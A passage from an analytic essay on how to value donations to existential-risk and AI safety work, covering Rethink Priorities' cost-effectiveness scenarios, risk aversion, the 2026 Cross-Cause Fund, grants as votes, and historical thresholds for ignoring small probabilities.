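| 2 | 20% | 55% | 1 to 10 | 0.3 | 47 |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.5 to 5 | 0.8 | 88 |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.5 to 5 | 1.6 | 188 |
| 5 | 90% | 55% | 1 to 10 | 1.5 | 200 |
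| 6 | 90% | 90% | 1 to 10 | 3.2 | 374 |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 5 to 15 | 7.2 | 844 |
| 8 | 90% | 55% | 5 to 15 | 3.5 | 422 |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 50 to 150 | 6.9 | 806 |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 50 to 150 | 72 | 8,525 |
| 11 | 90% | 90% | 500 to 1,000 | 567 | 67,125 |
| 12 | 20% | 55% | 500 to 1,000 | 55 | 6,320 |

In the four scenarios with a 20% chance of an effect, a backfire is between 0.1 and 1 times as large as a success. In the other scenarios, the upper limit is 0.6.

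Duffy judged how plausible each scenario was by giving it points for every assumption that favoured the project. For example, a 90% chance of an effect earned one point, and a reduction of 500 to 1,000 basis points per billion earned eight. She called scenarios 10 to 12 implausible because they scored six or more. Scenario 9 assumes a very large reduction if the project succeeds, but it counts as possible because its other assumptions are unfavourable.

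She based her idea of a normal reduction on earlier estimates. According to Clatterbuck, surveys of existential risk researchers typically find that an effective project averts between 0.1 and 10 basis points per billion dollars, or $100 million to $10 billion per basis point. Duffy also cites Eli Lifland's calculation, based on commonly assumed figures, that saving a life in the near term by reducing catastrophic risk costs $125 to $1,250. At 800,000 lives per basis point, that is $100 million to $1 billion per basis point. Both ranges match prices that Zhang gave in 2021 and may not be independent of them.

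Duffy estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, gains 19.1 years of healthy life per $1,000. A project that averts about 1.5 basis points of extinction risk per billion dollars, at a cost of roughly $670 million per basis point, does ten times as well. A rough calculation supports this. Averting 1.5 basis points of extinction risk keeps, in expectation, 1.2 million people alive at any one time. Over 150 years, that comes to 180 million years of life for $1 billion, or 180 years per $1,000.

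By Duffy's figures, a project is as cost-effective as malaria nets if it averts around 0.16 basis points of risk per billion dollars, or one basis point per $6 billion. Her break-even price is higher than Khorton's $3.5 billion because she also counts the next few generations. A project that meets Zhang's bar of $100 million per basis point would be about 60 times as good as nets, and one at Habryka's $1 billion about six times. Duffy thought such estimates were too imprecise to distinguish two causes unless one was at least ten times as good as the other, so she would treat a project at Habryka's price as roughly equal to nets.

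Animal welfare work did much better. Campaigns to free hens from cages gained the equivalent of 1,132 healthy human years per $1,000 when Duffy used Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much hens can feel. Only scenario 11 was more than ten times as cost-effective. When she assumed that hens feel far less, the figure fell to 73. Scenarios averting up to 3.5 basis points of risk per billion dollars were still within a factor of ten of the campaigns.

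Duffy acknowledged that some of her assumptions favour existential risk work. She assumed that every project does more good than harm on average, that a backfire is never larger than a success, and that even the conservative projects have a fairly high chance of having some effect. The last assumption is much more favourable than the cross-cause model's, which gives a project costing 80 to 200 times as much only a 2.7% chance of any effect. Giving scenario 4 the same 2.7% chance would cut its expected reduction from 1.6 to about 0.05 basis points per billion, well below the break-even point with malaria nets. Two models from the same research team would then lead to opposite conclusions because of an input that rests on judgement in both.

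### How risk aversion changes the ranking

Scenarios 7 and 9 avert almost the same amount of risk in expectation, but scenario 7 usually helps a little, while scenario 9 usually does nothing and often backfires when it does have an effect. Most people would care which one they funded, although a donor who maximises only expected value should be nearly indifferent.

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Duffy's companion report, distinguishes several attitudes that people tend to confuse. Someone with difference-making risk aversion dislikes the chance that their own money does nothing or makes things worse. Someone who wants to avoid the worst cares about how badly the world might turn out, whoever is responsible. Ambiguity aversion is reluctance to act when the probabilities are very uncertain.

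These attitudes can lead to opposite choices. Extinction is among the worst outcomes for the world, which is a reason to work on preventing it, but a donor who wants to make a difference has reason to spend the money elsewhere because a single donation will almost certainly not prevent extinction.

Duffy used two methods to represent difference-making risk aversion. One ranks the possible results of a donation from worst to best and gives extra weight to the worst. The other gives extra weight to bad results in proportion to how bad they are. Under both, a project gets credit only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.

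The ranking method has large effects even when the aversion is mild. Suppose a donor would choose a gamble on saving 1,000 people over saving 10 for certain only if the gamble had at least a 3% chance of success. A donor who maximised expected value would accept 1%. In a simple version of the method, the first donor replaces a probability *P* of success with *P*^1.31, which turns 3% into 1%. Smaller probabilities shrink by a much larger factor. Scenario 7 has roughly a 73 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe, which the donor treats as about 4 in a million, and about a 2.4 in a million chance of causing one, which the donor treats as about 3 in a million. The expected benefit is 30 times the expected harm before the adjustment and nearly equal to it afterwards. In scenario 8, where an effect has only a 55% chance of being good, the weighted harm is about seven times the weighted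 benefit.

Duffy also considered a more lenient view, on which lowering the probability of a catastrophe counts as making a difference even if no catastrophe was coming. A donor with this view is averse only to the chance that the project leaves the probability unchanged or raises it. The next table shows some of her results in powers of ten, so 2 means a gain of 100 units of value per $1,000 and −2 means a loss of 100. Numbers in the same column are comparable, but the units can differ between columns.

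| Project | No risk aversion | Difference-making, by rank (low) | Difference-making, by size (low) | Changes in probability count (higher aversion) | Avoiding the worst (moderate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 1.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −1.1 | 0.4 |
| Scenario 4 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Scenario 6 | 2.6 | about 0 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Scenario 7 | 2.9 | −1.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Scenario 8 | 2.6 | −2.1 | −2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
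| Scenario 9 | 2.9 | −2.7 | −2.7 | −2.6 | 2.1 |
| Malaria nets | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Cage-free campaigns, low weight on hens | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

Every project that has a 45% chance of backfiring if it has any effect becomes worse than doing nothing under slight difference-making risk aversion. Duffy writes that projects whose effects are 90% likely to be good remain better than doing nothing under small or moderate risk aversion. Her results support this under the method that weights by size, but under the ranking method, scenario 7 is already negative and scenario 6 is close to zero at the low setting. In the companion report, a donor who insists on a 3% chance in the gamble above should not fund any of the existential risk projects considered.

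Projects do far better when they get credit for changes in probability. Scenarios 4, 6 and 7 keep most of their value, and scenario 8 stays positive despite its high chance of backfire. Scenario 9 is still harmful because it combines that chance of backfire with an 80% chance of having no effect. This matters for AI safety, where a grant usually adds a little to work that many other people are doing. Duffy notes that the best account may lie between the two, crediting a project for a necessary contribution to a group of projects that together prevent a catastrophe, but she did not model that case.

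Duffy writes that wanting to avoid the worst makes existential risk work more attractive relative to other causes, but in her table this attitude lowers scenario 7's advantage over malaria nets from about 44 times to about 6. Besides extinction, the bad outcomes in her model include worlds where hens or shrimp suffer immensely. Clatterbuck likewise warns that the worst case may be a long and miserable future, such as life under an AI dictatorship, and that people who want to avoid the worst should pay special attention to the risk of backfire.

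A longer time horizon increases the harm from a backfire as much as the benefit from a success, so it does not make the riskier projects worthwhile under risk aversion. In the companion report, Duffy considered a project whose effects last 10,000 to 100,000 years. It had the highest value of any project under risk neutrality, at around 10⁵ units per $1,000, and the lowest under moderate difference-making risk aversion, at around −10⁵.

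Duffy based the levels of aversion on her own intuition and a Twitter poll. About a third of the poll's risk-averse respondents wanted more than a 5% chance of saving 1,000 people before they would give up saving 10 for certain, and she used 5% as the moderate level. Her results show how strongly a given attitude should affect a donor's choices. Whether donors should have that attitude is a philosophical question. Clatterbuck said in 2024 that she had become less inclined to difference-making risk aversion and more averse to ambiguity.

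Clatterbuck also applied these ideas to AI, but told her audience to treat the results with caution. She thought work on governance and on testing AI systems looked fairly safe. A pause in AI development seemed riskier to her, because it might let malicious developers get ahead.

### The 2026 successor

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among other funds with the help of a new model. Donors can run a version of the model with their own values in an online tool, the Donor Compass. The model scores each fund on effects such as years of human life gained, so it doesn't directly give a cost per basis point.

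Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives an example, using data from March 2026, for a donor who cares only about humans and gives some weight to the far future. The last column shows the scores if the donor distrusts the most optimistic results. In that case, the weight given to outcomes declines above the 97.5th percentile, to 1% of normal at the 99th and zero by the 99.9th.

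| Fund | Score when the donor is risk-neutral | Score when the donor distrusts the top results |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| AI | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell (global health) | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The AI fund falls from about a tenth of the biosecurity fund's score to by far the worst score of the four. Its negative score is about 25 times as large as its positive one, which implies that the positive score is a small difference between two much larger quantities. The discounted results at the top contribute roughly 2.8 × 10³¹, and everything else subtracts about 2.7 × 10³¹. If those top results were worth just 4% less, which is smaller than the uncertainty about the benefits or harms of AI safety grants, the AI fund would score zero even for a risk-neutral donor.

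Giving any meaningful weight to what happens more than 500 years from now produces enormous scores, positive or negative, for the catastrophic-risk funds. The team limits this effect by combining 14 sets of moral and empirical views, some of which ignore the far future. It also assumes that humanity is in a time of perils, partly because many people in the field believe this and partly because it makes the calculation manageable.

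Some of the new inputs are as informal as the old ones. For example, the team reduces the estimated value of the non-AI funds by 40% because AI may make their work obsolete or cut it short. A team member chose that figure after informally asking several people, including some at AI companies, and said that raising it to 90% would not send much more money to AI safety.

The uncertain inputs listed in Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* include how extinction risk is split among AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and how much particular projects can reduce those risks. Small changes in the split can redirect much of the money. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* therefore tells donors to be less confident in the division among the catastrophic-risk funds than in the other allocations.

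## One grant compared with the whole cause

A rate in basis points per billion dollars can be converted into a reduction in risk for any sum of money. One basis point per billion dollars is 10⁻¹³ per dollar, so a $1 million grant at that rate lowers the risk by 10⁻⁷, or 1 in 10 million. If the grant never makes things worse, this is also its probability of difference-making, the chance that it averts a catastrophe that would have happened without it.

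| Spending | At 1 basis point per billion | At 10 per billion | At 100 per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 grant | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 2 million |
| $1 million grant | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| $100 million grant | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $10 billion cause | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The middle column corresponds to Zhang's bar of $100 million per basis point, and the column to its left corresponds to Habryka's $1 billion. The bottom row represents a little more than five years of giving to AI safety at the level Manifund expects for 2026.

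These probabilities are different from the baseline risk. Suppose the baseline is 10% and a donor gives $1 million at the middle rate. Out of a million possible worlds, 900,000 would have no catastrophe even without the grant, 99,999 would have one despite the grant, and the grant would prevent one in the remaining world.

Moving down a column changes how impressive the number sounds, but not what a dollar achieves. At 10 basis points per billion, the $1 million grant saves an expected 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive, at $125 each. The $10 billion cause saves an expected 80 million, also at $125 each. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, an essay on when small chances should guide action, gives an everyday example. It estimates that crossing a road once without looking carries a risk of serious injury of about 8 in a million. Doing so every day for 50 years would raise the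 total risk to roughly one in seven.

### Whether returns stay constant

The bottom row is correct only if the ten-billionth dollar achieves as much as the first. Duffy's twelve scenarios for Rethink Priorities depend on the same assumption, which she lists as a limitation.

If the baseline risk is 10%, the $10 billion in the bottom right cell would remove all of it. It is more realistic to assume that each dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. If spending initially averts 100 basis points per billion, $10 billion then averts 6.3 percentage points instead of 10. If it initially averts 10 basis points per billion, the total is 0.95 points instead of 1, so this correction matters only for the optimistic estimates.

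Diminishing returns can matter much more. If the risk averted grows with the square root of spending, the last dollar averts half as much risk as the average dollar. If each tenfold increase in spending averts the same amount of risk, returns fall faster. If that pattern starts at $10 million, the last dollar of $10 billion averts about a seventh as much as the average dollar. Suppose the $10 billion reduces existential risk by one percentage point in total. The final $1 million grant would then have a 1 in 2 million chance of averting a catastrophe under the first assumption and a 1 in 7 million chance under the second. NunoSempere thinks the Long-Term Future Fund had "reasonably steep diminishing returns", which was one of his reasons for not using it as a benchmark.

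Zhang's prices apply to the next dollar spent, so extending them to $10 billion probably overstates what the cause achieves. Applying NunoSempere's figure to new grants probably overstates what each achieves, because the figure is an average for the whole field.

Returns can also increase. Suppose AI poses two independent dangers, each with a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe, so the total risk is 51%. Removing one danger lowers the total by 21 percentage points, to 30%, and removing the other then lowers it by 30 points, to zero. The second success is worth more because no other danger remains that could cause a catastrophe anyway. Dangers outside AI affect the value of a success in the same way. A programme that eliminates a 1% risk averts 100 basis points if humanity faces no other threat, but only one basis point if other threats are 99% likely to destroy humanity anyway.

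Fixed costs make returns uneven. If a lobbying campaign needs $5 million to run at all, $50,000 on its own achieves nothing. But a donor rarely gives alone. Suppose other donors will give between $2.5 million and $7.5 million, with every amount equally likely. Then there is a 1% chance that the $50,000 takes the campaign past its minimum. At 10 basis points per billion, the $5 million campaign has a 5 in a million chance of averting catastrophe. The grant's chance of averting catastrophe is 1% of that, or 1 in 20 million, which matches the figure in the table.

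The agreement depends on the donor not knowing what others will give. A donor who can see that the campaign is $50,000 short should value the gift at the whole campaign's 5 in a million. If the campaign already has its minimum, or has no prospect of reaching it, the gift does nothing for the launch. A small donor can benefit a lot from asking an organisation what it would do without the money.

### Grants as votes

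An existential catastrophe either happens or it doesn't, so a grant can avert one only by changing the outcome. People sometimes conclude that a small grant has practically no chance of mattering. Voters in large elections face the same problem, and the mathematics of that case is well developed.

Ord, in *Casting the Decisive Vote*, derives a minimum for the chance that one vote decides a two-candidate election. Let *n* be the number of other voters, and *p* the underdog's chance of winning. He assumes only that the forecast of the vote share has a single peak, and then reasons as follows:

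1. A tie divides the possible results into two halves, one for each winner. The peak can lie in only one of them.
2. In the half without the peak, results become more likely, or at least no less likely, as they approach a tie.
3. That half contains about *n*/2 possible results, and their probabilities add up to at least *p*.
4. The tie is least likely if the probability is spread evenly over that half. Each result then has a probability of *p* divided by *n*/2.

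The chance of a decisive vote is therefore at least 2*p*/*n*. This lower bound is 1/*n* in an even race, 1/(5*n*) if the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, and 1/(50*n*) if the underdog has a 1% chance.

Detailed forecasts of real elections give similar chances. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) used state polls from a week before the 2008 American presidential election to estimate that the average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding it. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, the chance was about 1 in 10 million, the same as for a $1 million grant at one basis point per billion dollars.

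Such a small chance can still justify voting, because the number of people who benefit grows as fast as the chance shrinks. Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, writes the expected social benefit of a vote as

½ × *b* × *N* × *d*

where *b* is the average benefit to each citizen if the better candidate wins, *N* is the number of citizens, and *d* is the chance that the vote is decisive. The half is there because a decisive vote only makes or breaks a tie, which he assumes a coin toss would settle. If *d* is 1/*N*, the two cancel and the vote is worth *b*/2. Barnett suggests that a president who spent tax revenue 5% more efficiently would benefit each American by about $500 a year. A vote with a 1/*N* chance of electing that president would be worth $250 to the public, whether the country had a million citizens or 300 million.

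A similar model works for grants. Suppose that averting a catastrophe takes some total amount of safety spending, but nobody knows how much. A grant is decisive if the field would reach the required amount with the grant but not without it. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that a catastrophe is coming which $10 billion or less would avert, and that the required amount is equally likely to be anywhere up to $10 billion. A field that spends $10 billion then has a 1% chance of averting a catastrophe. The required amount is equally likely to fall in any of the 10,000 steps of $1 million, so the last $1 million has a 1 in a million chance of being decisive, which is its proportional share of the 1%.

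If the amounts aren't equally likely, Ord's reasoning about the peak also applies. Someone who thinks the field probably hasn't yet spent the required amount should expect the next grant to do better than the average past one, because each further million is more likely to be the one that reaches that amount, but should expect it to do worse if they think spending has already passed the most likely amount. So returns can rise, stay constant or fall even when outcomes are all-or-nothing.

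The chance of being decisive is absurdly small only if one is very sure of the outcome in advance. Ord discusses an example by the philosopher Jason Brennan, in which each of 122 million voters independently has a 50.5% chance of supporting the same candidate, and the chance of a tie is about 1 in 10²⁶⁵⁹. With so many independent voters, the result would almost certainly be very close to 50.5%, and no real forecaster knows a vote share that precisely. If the 50.5% could be anything from 40% to 60%, the chance of a tie would be about 5/*n*, where *n* is the number of voters. Ord adds that in 1985 a single vote settled control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, which had 2.46 million voters. A funder who claimed to know to within 1% how much spending AI safety requires would be making Brennan's mistake.

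Some elections are foregone conclusions. Gelman (2024) points out in the discussion of *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* that 15 to 20 million Californians vote for president, but the chance of a tie there is far below 1 in 20 million. One reader described an election in which a foreign power has compromised the voting machines, so no vote matters however close the count is. A grant can likewise make no difference, either because the researcher works on a problem that companies are certain to solve for commercial reasons or because the researcher produces a safety method that no company would ever adopt.

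When success depends on several steps, the overall chance is the product of each step's chance. Ord's example is a parliamentary election, in which a vote must decide a constituency and that constituency must decide the nation. If the local underdog has a 25% chance of winning and the national underdog has a 10% chance, he puts the minimum chance that one vote decides the election at a tenth of 1/*n*, where *n* is now the number of voters in the whole country. A grant for a safety technique averts a catastrophe only if researchers develop the technique, a company adopts it, and it affects a system that would otherwise have caused the catastrophe. Estimating the last step alone overstates the grant's chance of success.

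The voting analogy also shows why the chances that individual grants make the difference need not add up to the chance that the whole cause does. If three committee members each vote at random, any one of them is decisive when the other two disagree, which happens half the time. The three chances add up to 150%, because both members of the majority are decisive in a 2–1 vote. Conversely, if each of two safety projects would have been enough on its own to avert a catastrophe, neither makes a difference given the other, although together they avert it.

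One of Gelman's readers rejected this way of calculating. The reader argued that everyone would be worse off if all rational people stayed at home because one vote rarely matters, so each voter should consider what happens if people like them all vote. Gelman replied that he and his co-authors were asking what one person who cares about others has reason to do. The two approaches give a donor about the same cost-effectiveness. At the middle rate, one donor who gives $1 million has a 1 in a million chance of averting catastrophe, while a thousand like-minded donors who each give that amount have a 1 in 1,000 chance but spend a thousand times as much.

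### Changing the risk and averting the catastrophe

"Making a difference" can mean changing the level of risk or changing what actually happens. The probability of doing one can differ from the probability of doing the other by a factor of tens of thousands.

Duffy's scenario 4 is a $100 million project with a 90% chance of having some effect on existential risk and a 90% chance that any effect is good. The project therefore has an 81% chance of lowering the risk, a 9% chance of raising it and a 10% chance of having no effect. Its expected reduction is 1.6 basis points per billion dollars, or 0.16 of a basis point for $100 million. Its net chance of averting a catastrophe is about 1.6 in 100,000.

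A fundraiser could truthfully say that this project will very probably make the world safer, even though it will almost certainly not prevent a catastrophe. The project is 50,000 times as likely to lower the risk as to prevent a catastrophe, because each success lowers the risk so little.

Close elections that go to a recount show how the two meanings fit together. A vote can affect the expected outcome of such an election even though there may be no single vote that settles it. Suppose each additional vote within a range of 1,000 raises a candidate's chance of winning the recount by a tenth of a percentage point. The count is about 1,000 times as likely to fall in that range as on any one number, so the expected effect of a vote is the same as if one exact count separated losing from winning. A safety grant usually works in this gradual way, so it can reduce expected risk without any identifiable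 dollar having saved the world.

How to divide the money depends partly on which meaning a donor has in mind. Spreading it across projects makes it much more likely that some of it changes the level of risk. If ten independent projects each have a 20% chance of doing so, there is an 89% chance that at least one does. But spreading the money barely changes the chance of averting a catastrophe. If ten equally good projects each have a 1 in 10 million chance of averting one, their combined chance is almost exactly 1 in a million, which is also the chance for a single project that receives all the money at constant returns.

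### Net and gross probabilities

A grant reduces risk by the chance that it averts a catastrophe minus the chance that it causes one. If a grant has a 3 in a million chance of averting a catastrophe and a 2 in a million chance of causing one, the net reduction is 1 in a million. A grant of the same size with a 1 in a million chance of averting a catastrophe and no chance of causing one has the same cost per basis point.

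Duffy's scenarios 4 and 5 show how much a net figure can leave out. Scenario 5 averts about as much risk as scenario 4 on average and achieves more when it succeeds, but only 55% of its effects are good. The next table assumes that a backfire is typically 0.3 times as large as a success, and that only projects which raise overall risk cause catastrophes.

| For $100 million | Scenario 4 | Scenario 5 |
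|---|---|---|
| Chance of lowering the risk | 81% | 49.5% |
| Chance of raising the risk | 9% | 40.5% |
| Chance of averting a catastrophe | 16.6 in a million | 19.9 in a million |
| Chance of causing a catastrophe | 0.6 in a million | 4.9 in a million |
| Net chance | 16 in a million | 15 in a million |

Scenario 5 is about nine times as likely to cause a catastrophe, but a funder who looked only at basis points per billion would see almost no difference between the two. The true gross figures may be higher for both. A project that lowers risk overall can still cause a catastrophe in some circumstances, just as a good vaccine can harm a few of the people who take it.

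Larger gross figures make it harder to be confident that a grant helps at all. In the example with 3 and 2 in a million, the net benefit disappears if the true chance of averting a catastrophe is 2 in a million, or if the true chance of causing one is 3 in a million. If the errors in the two gross figures are independent and each has a standard deviation of a factor of two, the probability that the grant does more good than harm is only about 66%. Under the same assumptions, it is 92% for scenario 5 and above 99.9% for scenario 4. If the standard deviation is closer to a factor of ten, the first grant's probability falls to 55%.

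An error that affects only the estimated benefit or only the estimated harm can make a harmful grant look beneficial. For example, a funder might fail to notice that a safety technique also makes AI systems more capable. If the funder instead overestimates an organisation's influence, the gross benefit and the gross harm are both too high in the same proportion, so correcting the error shrinks the net benefit but leaves it positive.

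Spending more doesn't solve this problem. A user of Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model pointed out that a larger project is more likely both to succeed and to backfire. If the whole $10 billion cause consisted of grants like the one in the example, and returns stayed constant, it would have a 3% chance of averting a catastrophe and a 2% chance of causing one. Ten thousand such grants would all share the same uncertainty about whether that kind of work helps. A funder can reduce the uncertainty by supporting different kinds of work, or by paying for research into the possible harms before expanding a programme.

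A donor who maximises expected value should still make the grant with a net chance of 1 in a million if nothing better is available. But because the grant could backfire, the donor should also pay more to find out whether it would reduce or increase the risk, since the answer could change the decision.

### The $100,000 question

If returns are constant, spending $100,000 to reduce existential risk by 0.00001% is as good as spending $100 million to reduce it by 0.01%. Zhang accepted this in principle, but his bar applied only to resilient estimates, and he didn't know how anyone could get a resilient estimate of such a small effect.

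The most concrete exception he could think of was in asteroid defence. If the risk from asteroids this century is one in a million, a project that removes a tenth of it lowers existential risk by 0.00001 percentage points. He would consider that a good deal for $100,000, provided the project had negligible downside risk and someone outside the effective altruism movement could carry it out with little oversight. The estimate is based on an observed rate of impacts and a fraction that engineers can check.

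One reader of *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* drew the same distinction, arguing that a one-in-a-trillion chance can be respectable if it comes from a well-tested statistical model, but that an invented probability could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. The author largely agreed but preferred to discount an estimate more heavily the further it is from solid evidence.

AI safety has no record comparable to the one for asteroid impacts. A funder can still estimate the effect of a small grant by starting from the whole field, as NunoSempere does, and multiplying the field's risk reduction per dollar by the size of the grant. For a typical grant, the estimate is proportionally as reliable as the field's rate. If that rate could be wrong by a factor of ten, so could the estimate for a $100,000 grant.

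The difficulty comes when a funder claims that a particular small grant is much better than typical. Suppose grants really differ from one another by a factor of about three, but a quick assessment is typically wrong by a factor of ten. If a grant looks 100 times as good as the typical one, most of that is likely to be error, and the best guess is that it is 2.3 times as good. If a careful study reduces the typical error to a factor of two, the best guess for the same result is about 27 times as good. (Both calculations treat the differences and the errors as lognormal.)

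A study like that is affordable for a large grant. At $1 million, it would add 1% to the cost of a $100 million project, but it would cost ten times as much as a $100,000 grant. Similarly, if the staff time to find and check a grant costs $10,000, it adds 10% to the cost of the small grant and 0.01% to the cost of the large one. A funder can reduce these costs by assessing a category of grants once, such as stipends for new researchers, and then making many small grants within it after only a brief check of each.

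## Whether the probabilities are Pascalian

A one-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe strikes many people as too small to act on, even with billions of lives at stake. Some of them call donations to AI safety a Pascal's mugging. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to bet on God's existence. In the mugging, an unarmed stranger promises an enormous benefit in exchange for a wallet. The victim doesn't believe him, but the stranger can keep raising the promised benefit until even a tiny chance of receiving it is worth more than the wallet. Someone who decides by multiplying probabilities by payoffs must then hand it over.

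Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "Pascal's mugging" to describe a technical problem. One standard way of assigning probabilities halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit of information it takes to state, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less probable. But a few extra symbols are enough to write down a number vastly larger than the 10⁸⁰ atoms in the visible universe. The reward a mugger promises can therefore grow much faster than its probability shrinks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom retold the story with a smaller offer, a quintillion (10¹⁸) days of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that he would give a random stranger less than a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of being able to deliver that. He later regretted the term, because people now apply it to any charitable appeal with high stakes, whatever the probability.

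### Which probability counts

People who work on AI safety often answer the charge that the probabilities are Pascalian by pointing out that the risk of catastrophe is high. In 2026 Thornley argued that this answer fails, although he too rejected the charge.

His example is a coin that God will flip at the end of time, sending everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. In a dark alley, a stranger offers to make the coin land heads in return for a passerby's wallet. The passerby puts the chance that the stranger is telling the truth at "1 in a bajillion", and the stranger replies that the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people. When the passerby objects that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, the stranger says it can't be one, because the chance of hell is 50%.

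The 50% risk shouldn't persuade anyone to pay the stranger, because it is the baseline risk and would be the same if he had never appeared. The offer is a Pascal's mugging because the probability that paying him changes the result is minute. Similarly, a 10% risk from AI doesn't show that a donation to AI safety is a sensible bet.

Thornley still thinks that AI safety passes the test. The outcome is not yet settled, and he reckons that his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies, so they can influence someone who influences someone with power. He called a person's chance of averting catastrophe "high, or at least high enough", but gave no figure, saying only that it was far better than 1 in a bajillion. One reader asked him for an estimate, and asked how high the chance must be to justify a whole career rather than a small precaution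 such as wearing a seatbelt.

An older defence of AI safety work contains an illustrative estimate. It assumes a 10% chance of superintelligent AI within a century and a 30% chance that people can make it safe if they work harder and earlier. It also assumes that a team of five would raise the chance of success by a hundredth of that 30%, or 0.3 percentage points. This gives the team a 0.03% chance of making the difference, and each member's share is 0.006%, or about 1 in 17,000.

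Those five people would have enlarged the field of the time by 20%, but would enlarge a field of 1,100 people by less than half a percent. If a newcomer's effect is proportional to their share of the workforce, each member's chance falls to about 1 in 730,000. If a career costs $2 million, that is roughly 7 basis points per billion dollars, close to the rate at which Zhang would readily fund a project. Every input is a guess, so the agreement is partly luck, but it suggests what "high enough" might mean in practice.

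Thornley's readers raised several objections:

- People who cite the high risk are usually discussing what society should do, and they take for granted that strong action by governments would help. Thornley accepted this defence for governments. For an individual, he thought it far too doubtful to assume that a high risk implies a good chance of averting it.
- Paying the mugger either helps or does nothing, but AI safety work can also bring the catastrophe closer, and people in the field disagree about which projects do so. Thornley agreed that the chance of causing a catastrophe has to count as well.
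- Defenders of AI safety often ask whether voting and cancer research are muggings too. One reader answered that every voter helps to keep democracy working, whether or not the vote is decisive, and that a cancer researcher has a decent chance of a real advance. In AI safety, people find it harder both to make a difference and to know whether they have made one.

### Where philosophers have put the cut-off

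If some probabilities are too small to act on, there should be a threshold below which they can be ignored. *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'* (Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, 2010) translates one of the earliest attempts to find it. Buffon, a French naturalist, observed in 1777 that a healthy man of 56 has no fear of dying within the next 24 hours, although the mortality tables put the odds at 1 in 10,190. Buffon reasoned that no fear is stronger than the fear of death, so people should treat any chance of about 1 in 10,000 or less as zero, whether they fear the event or hope for it. He gave the example of a man who buys a ticket every day in a lottery with one prize and ten thousand blanks, and proposed to discourage him by betting him at even odds that he would die before winning.

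The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli approved of the method but thought the number should be 1 in 100,000, because the tables include people who are already ill and do fear death. Buffon conceded that the odds for a healthy man might be a little longer, but he saw hardly any need to go as far as Bernoulli's figure.

In 1785 Condorcet set a limit of 1 in 144,768 on the risk of convicting an innocent person, as Daston (2007) describes in *Condorcet and the Meaning of Enlightenment*. He wanted to base it on a risk that anyone would take without a second thought, ideally that of crossing from Dover to Calais in calm weather on a sound boat. Nobody had statistics for the crossing, so he used the difference between the risks of dying within a week at two neighbouring ages, such as 39 and 40. He insisted that people must take the risk voluntarily and knowingly, and he excluded risks that they neglect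 because they can't avoid them, which seem to include Buffon's daily risk of death. Condorcet's number is also a limit on the harm a just society may do to a citizen, so it is awkward to apply to the chance that a donation does good.

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton argues that people should discount very small probabilities to zero, however large the payoff. His reason is that people who always maximise expected utility will, in some situations, needlessly and almost certainly end up poor and near death. The cut-off usually attributed to him is roughly 5 in 10¹⁶, far lower than older proposals.

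Gregory Lewis, who made the estimate about crossing a road without looking, suggests that a probability of one in a million or more should never prompt worries about Pascal's mugging. He leaves open what to do about much smaller probabilities.

The next table shows how much a donor would have to give for the chance of averting a catastrophe to reach each level.

| Proposed level | At 1 basis point per billion | At 10 per billion | At 100 per billion |
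|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $100 million | $10 million |
| Bernoulli, 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | $69 million | $6.9 million | $690,000 |
| Lewis, 1 in 1 million | $10 million | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Monton, 5 in 10¹⁶ | half a cent | a twentieth of a cent | a two-hundredth of a cent |

At the middle rate, a $1 million grant's chance of averting a catastrophe is one hundredth of Buffon's cut-off, equal to Lewis's, and two billion times Monton's. A $10 billion cause passes every test in the table at all three rates. Even at 1 basis point per billion dollars, its chance is 0.1%, ten times Buffon's cut-off. The choice of cut-off therefore decides whether a single grant is Pascalian but hardly affects the verdict on the whole cause.

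A reader of Yudkowsky's proposed a stricter test, which starts to give less weight to outcomes when they are so unlikely that we would expect fewer than one of their kind in human history. For a project on the scale of making AI safe, the reader put this threshold at about a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. A $10 billion cause would be right at the threshold if each $1 billion averted 1 basis point of existential risk, and well above it if each averted 10.

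### Small chances people already act on

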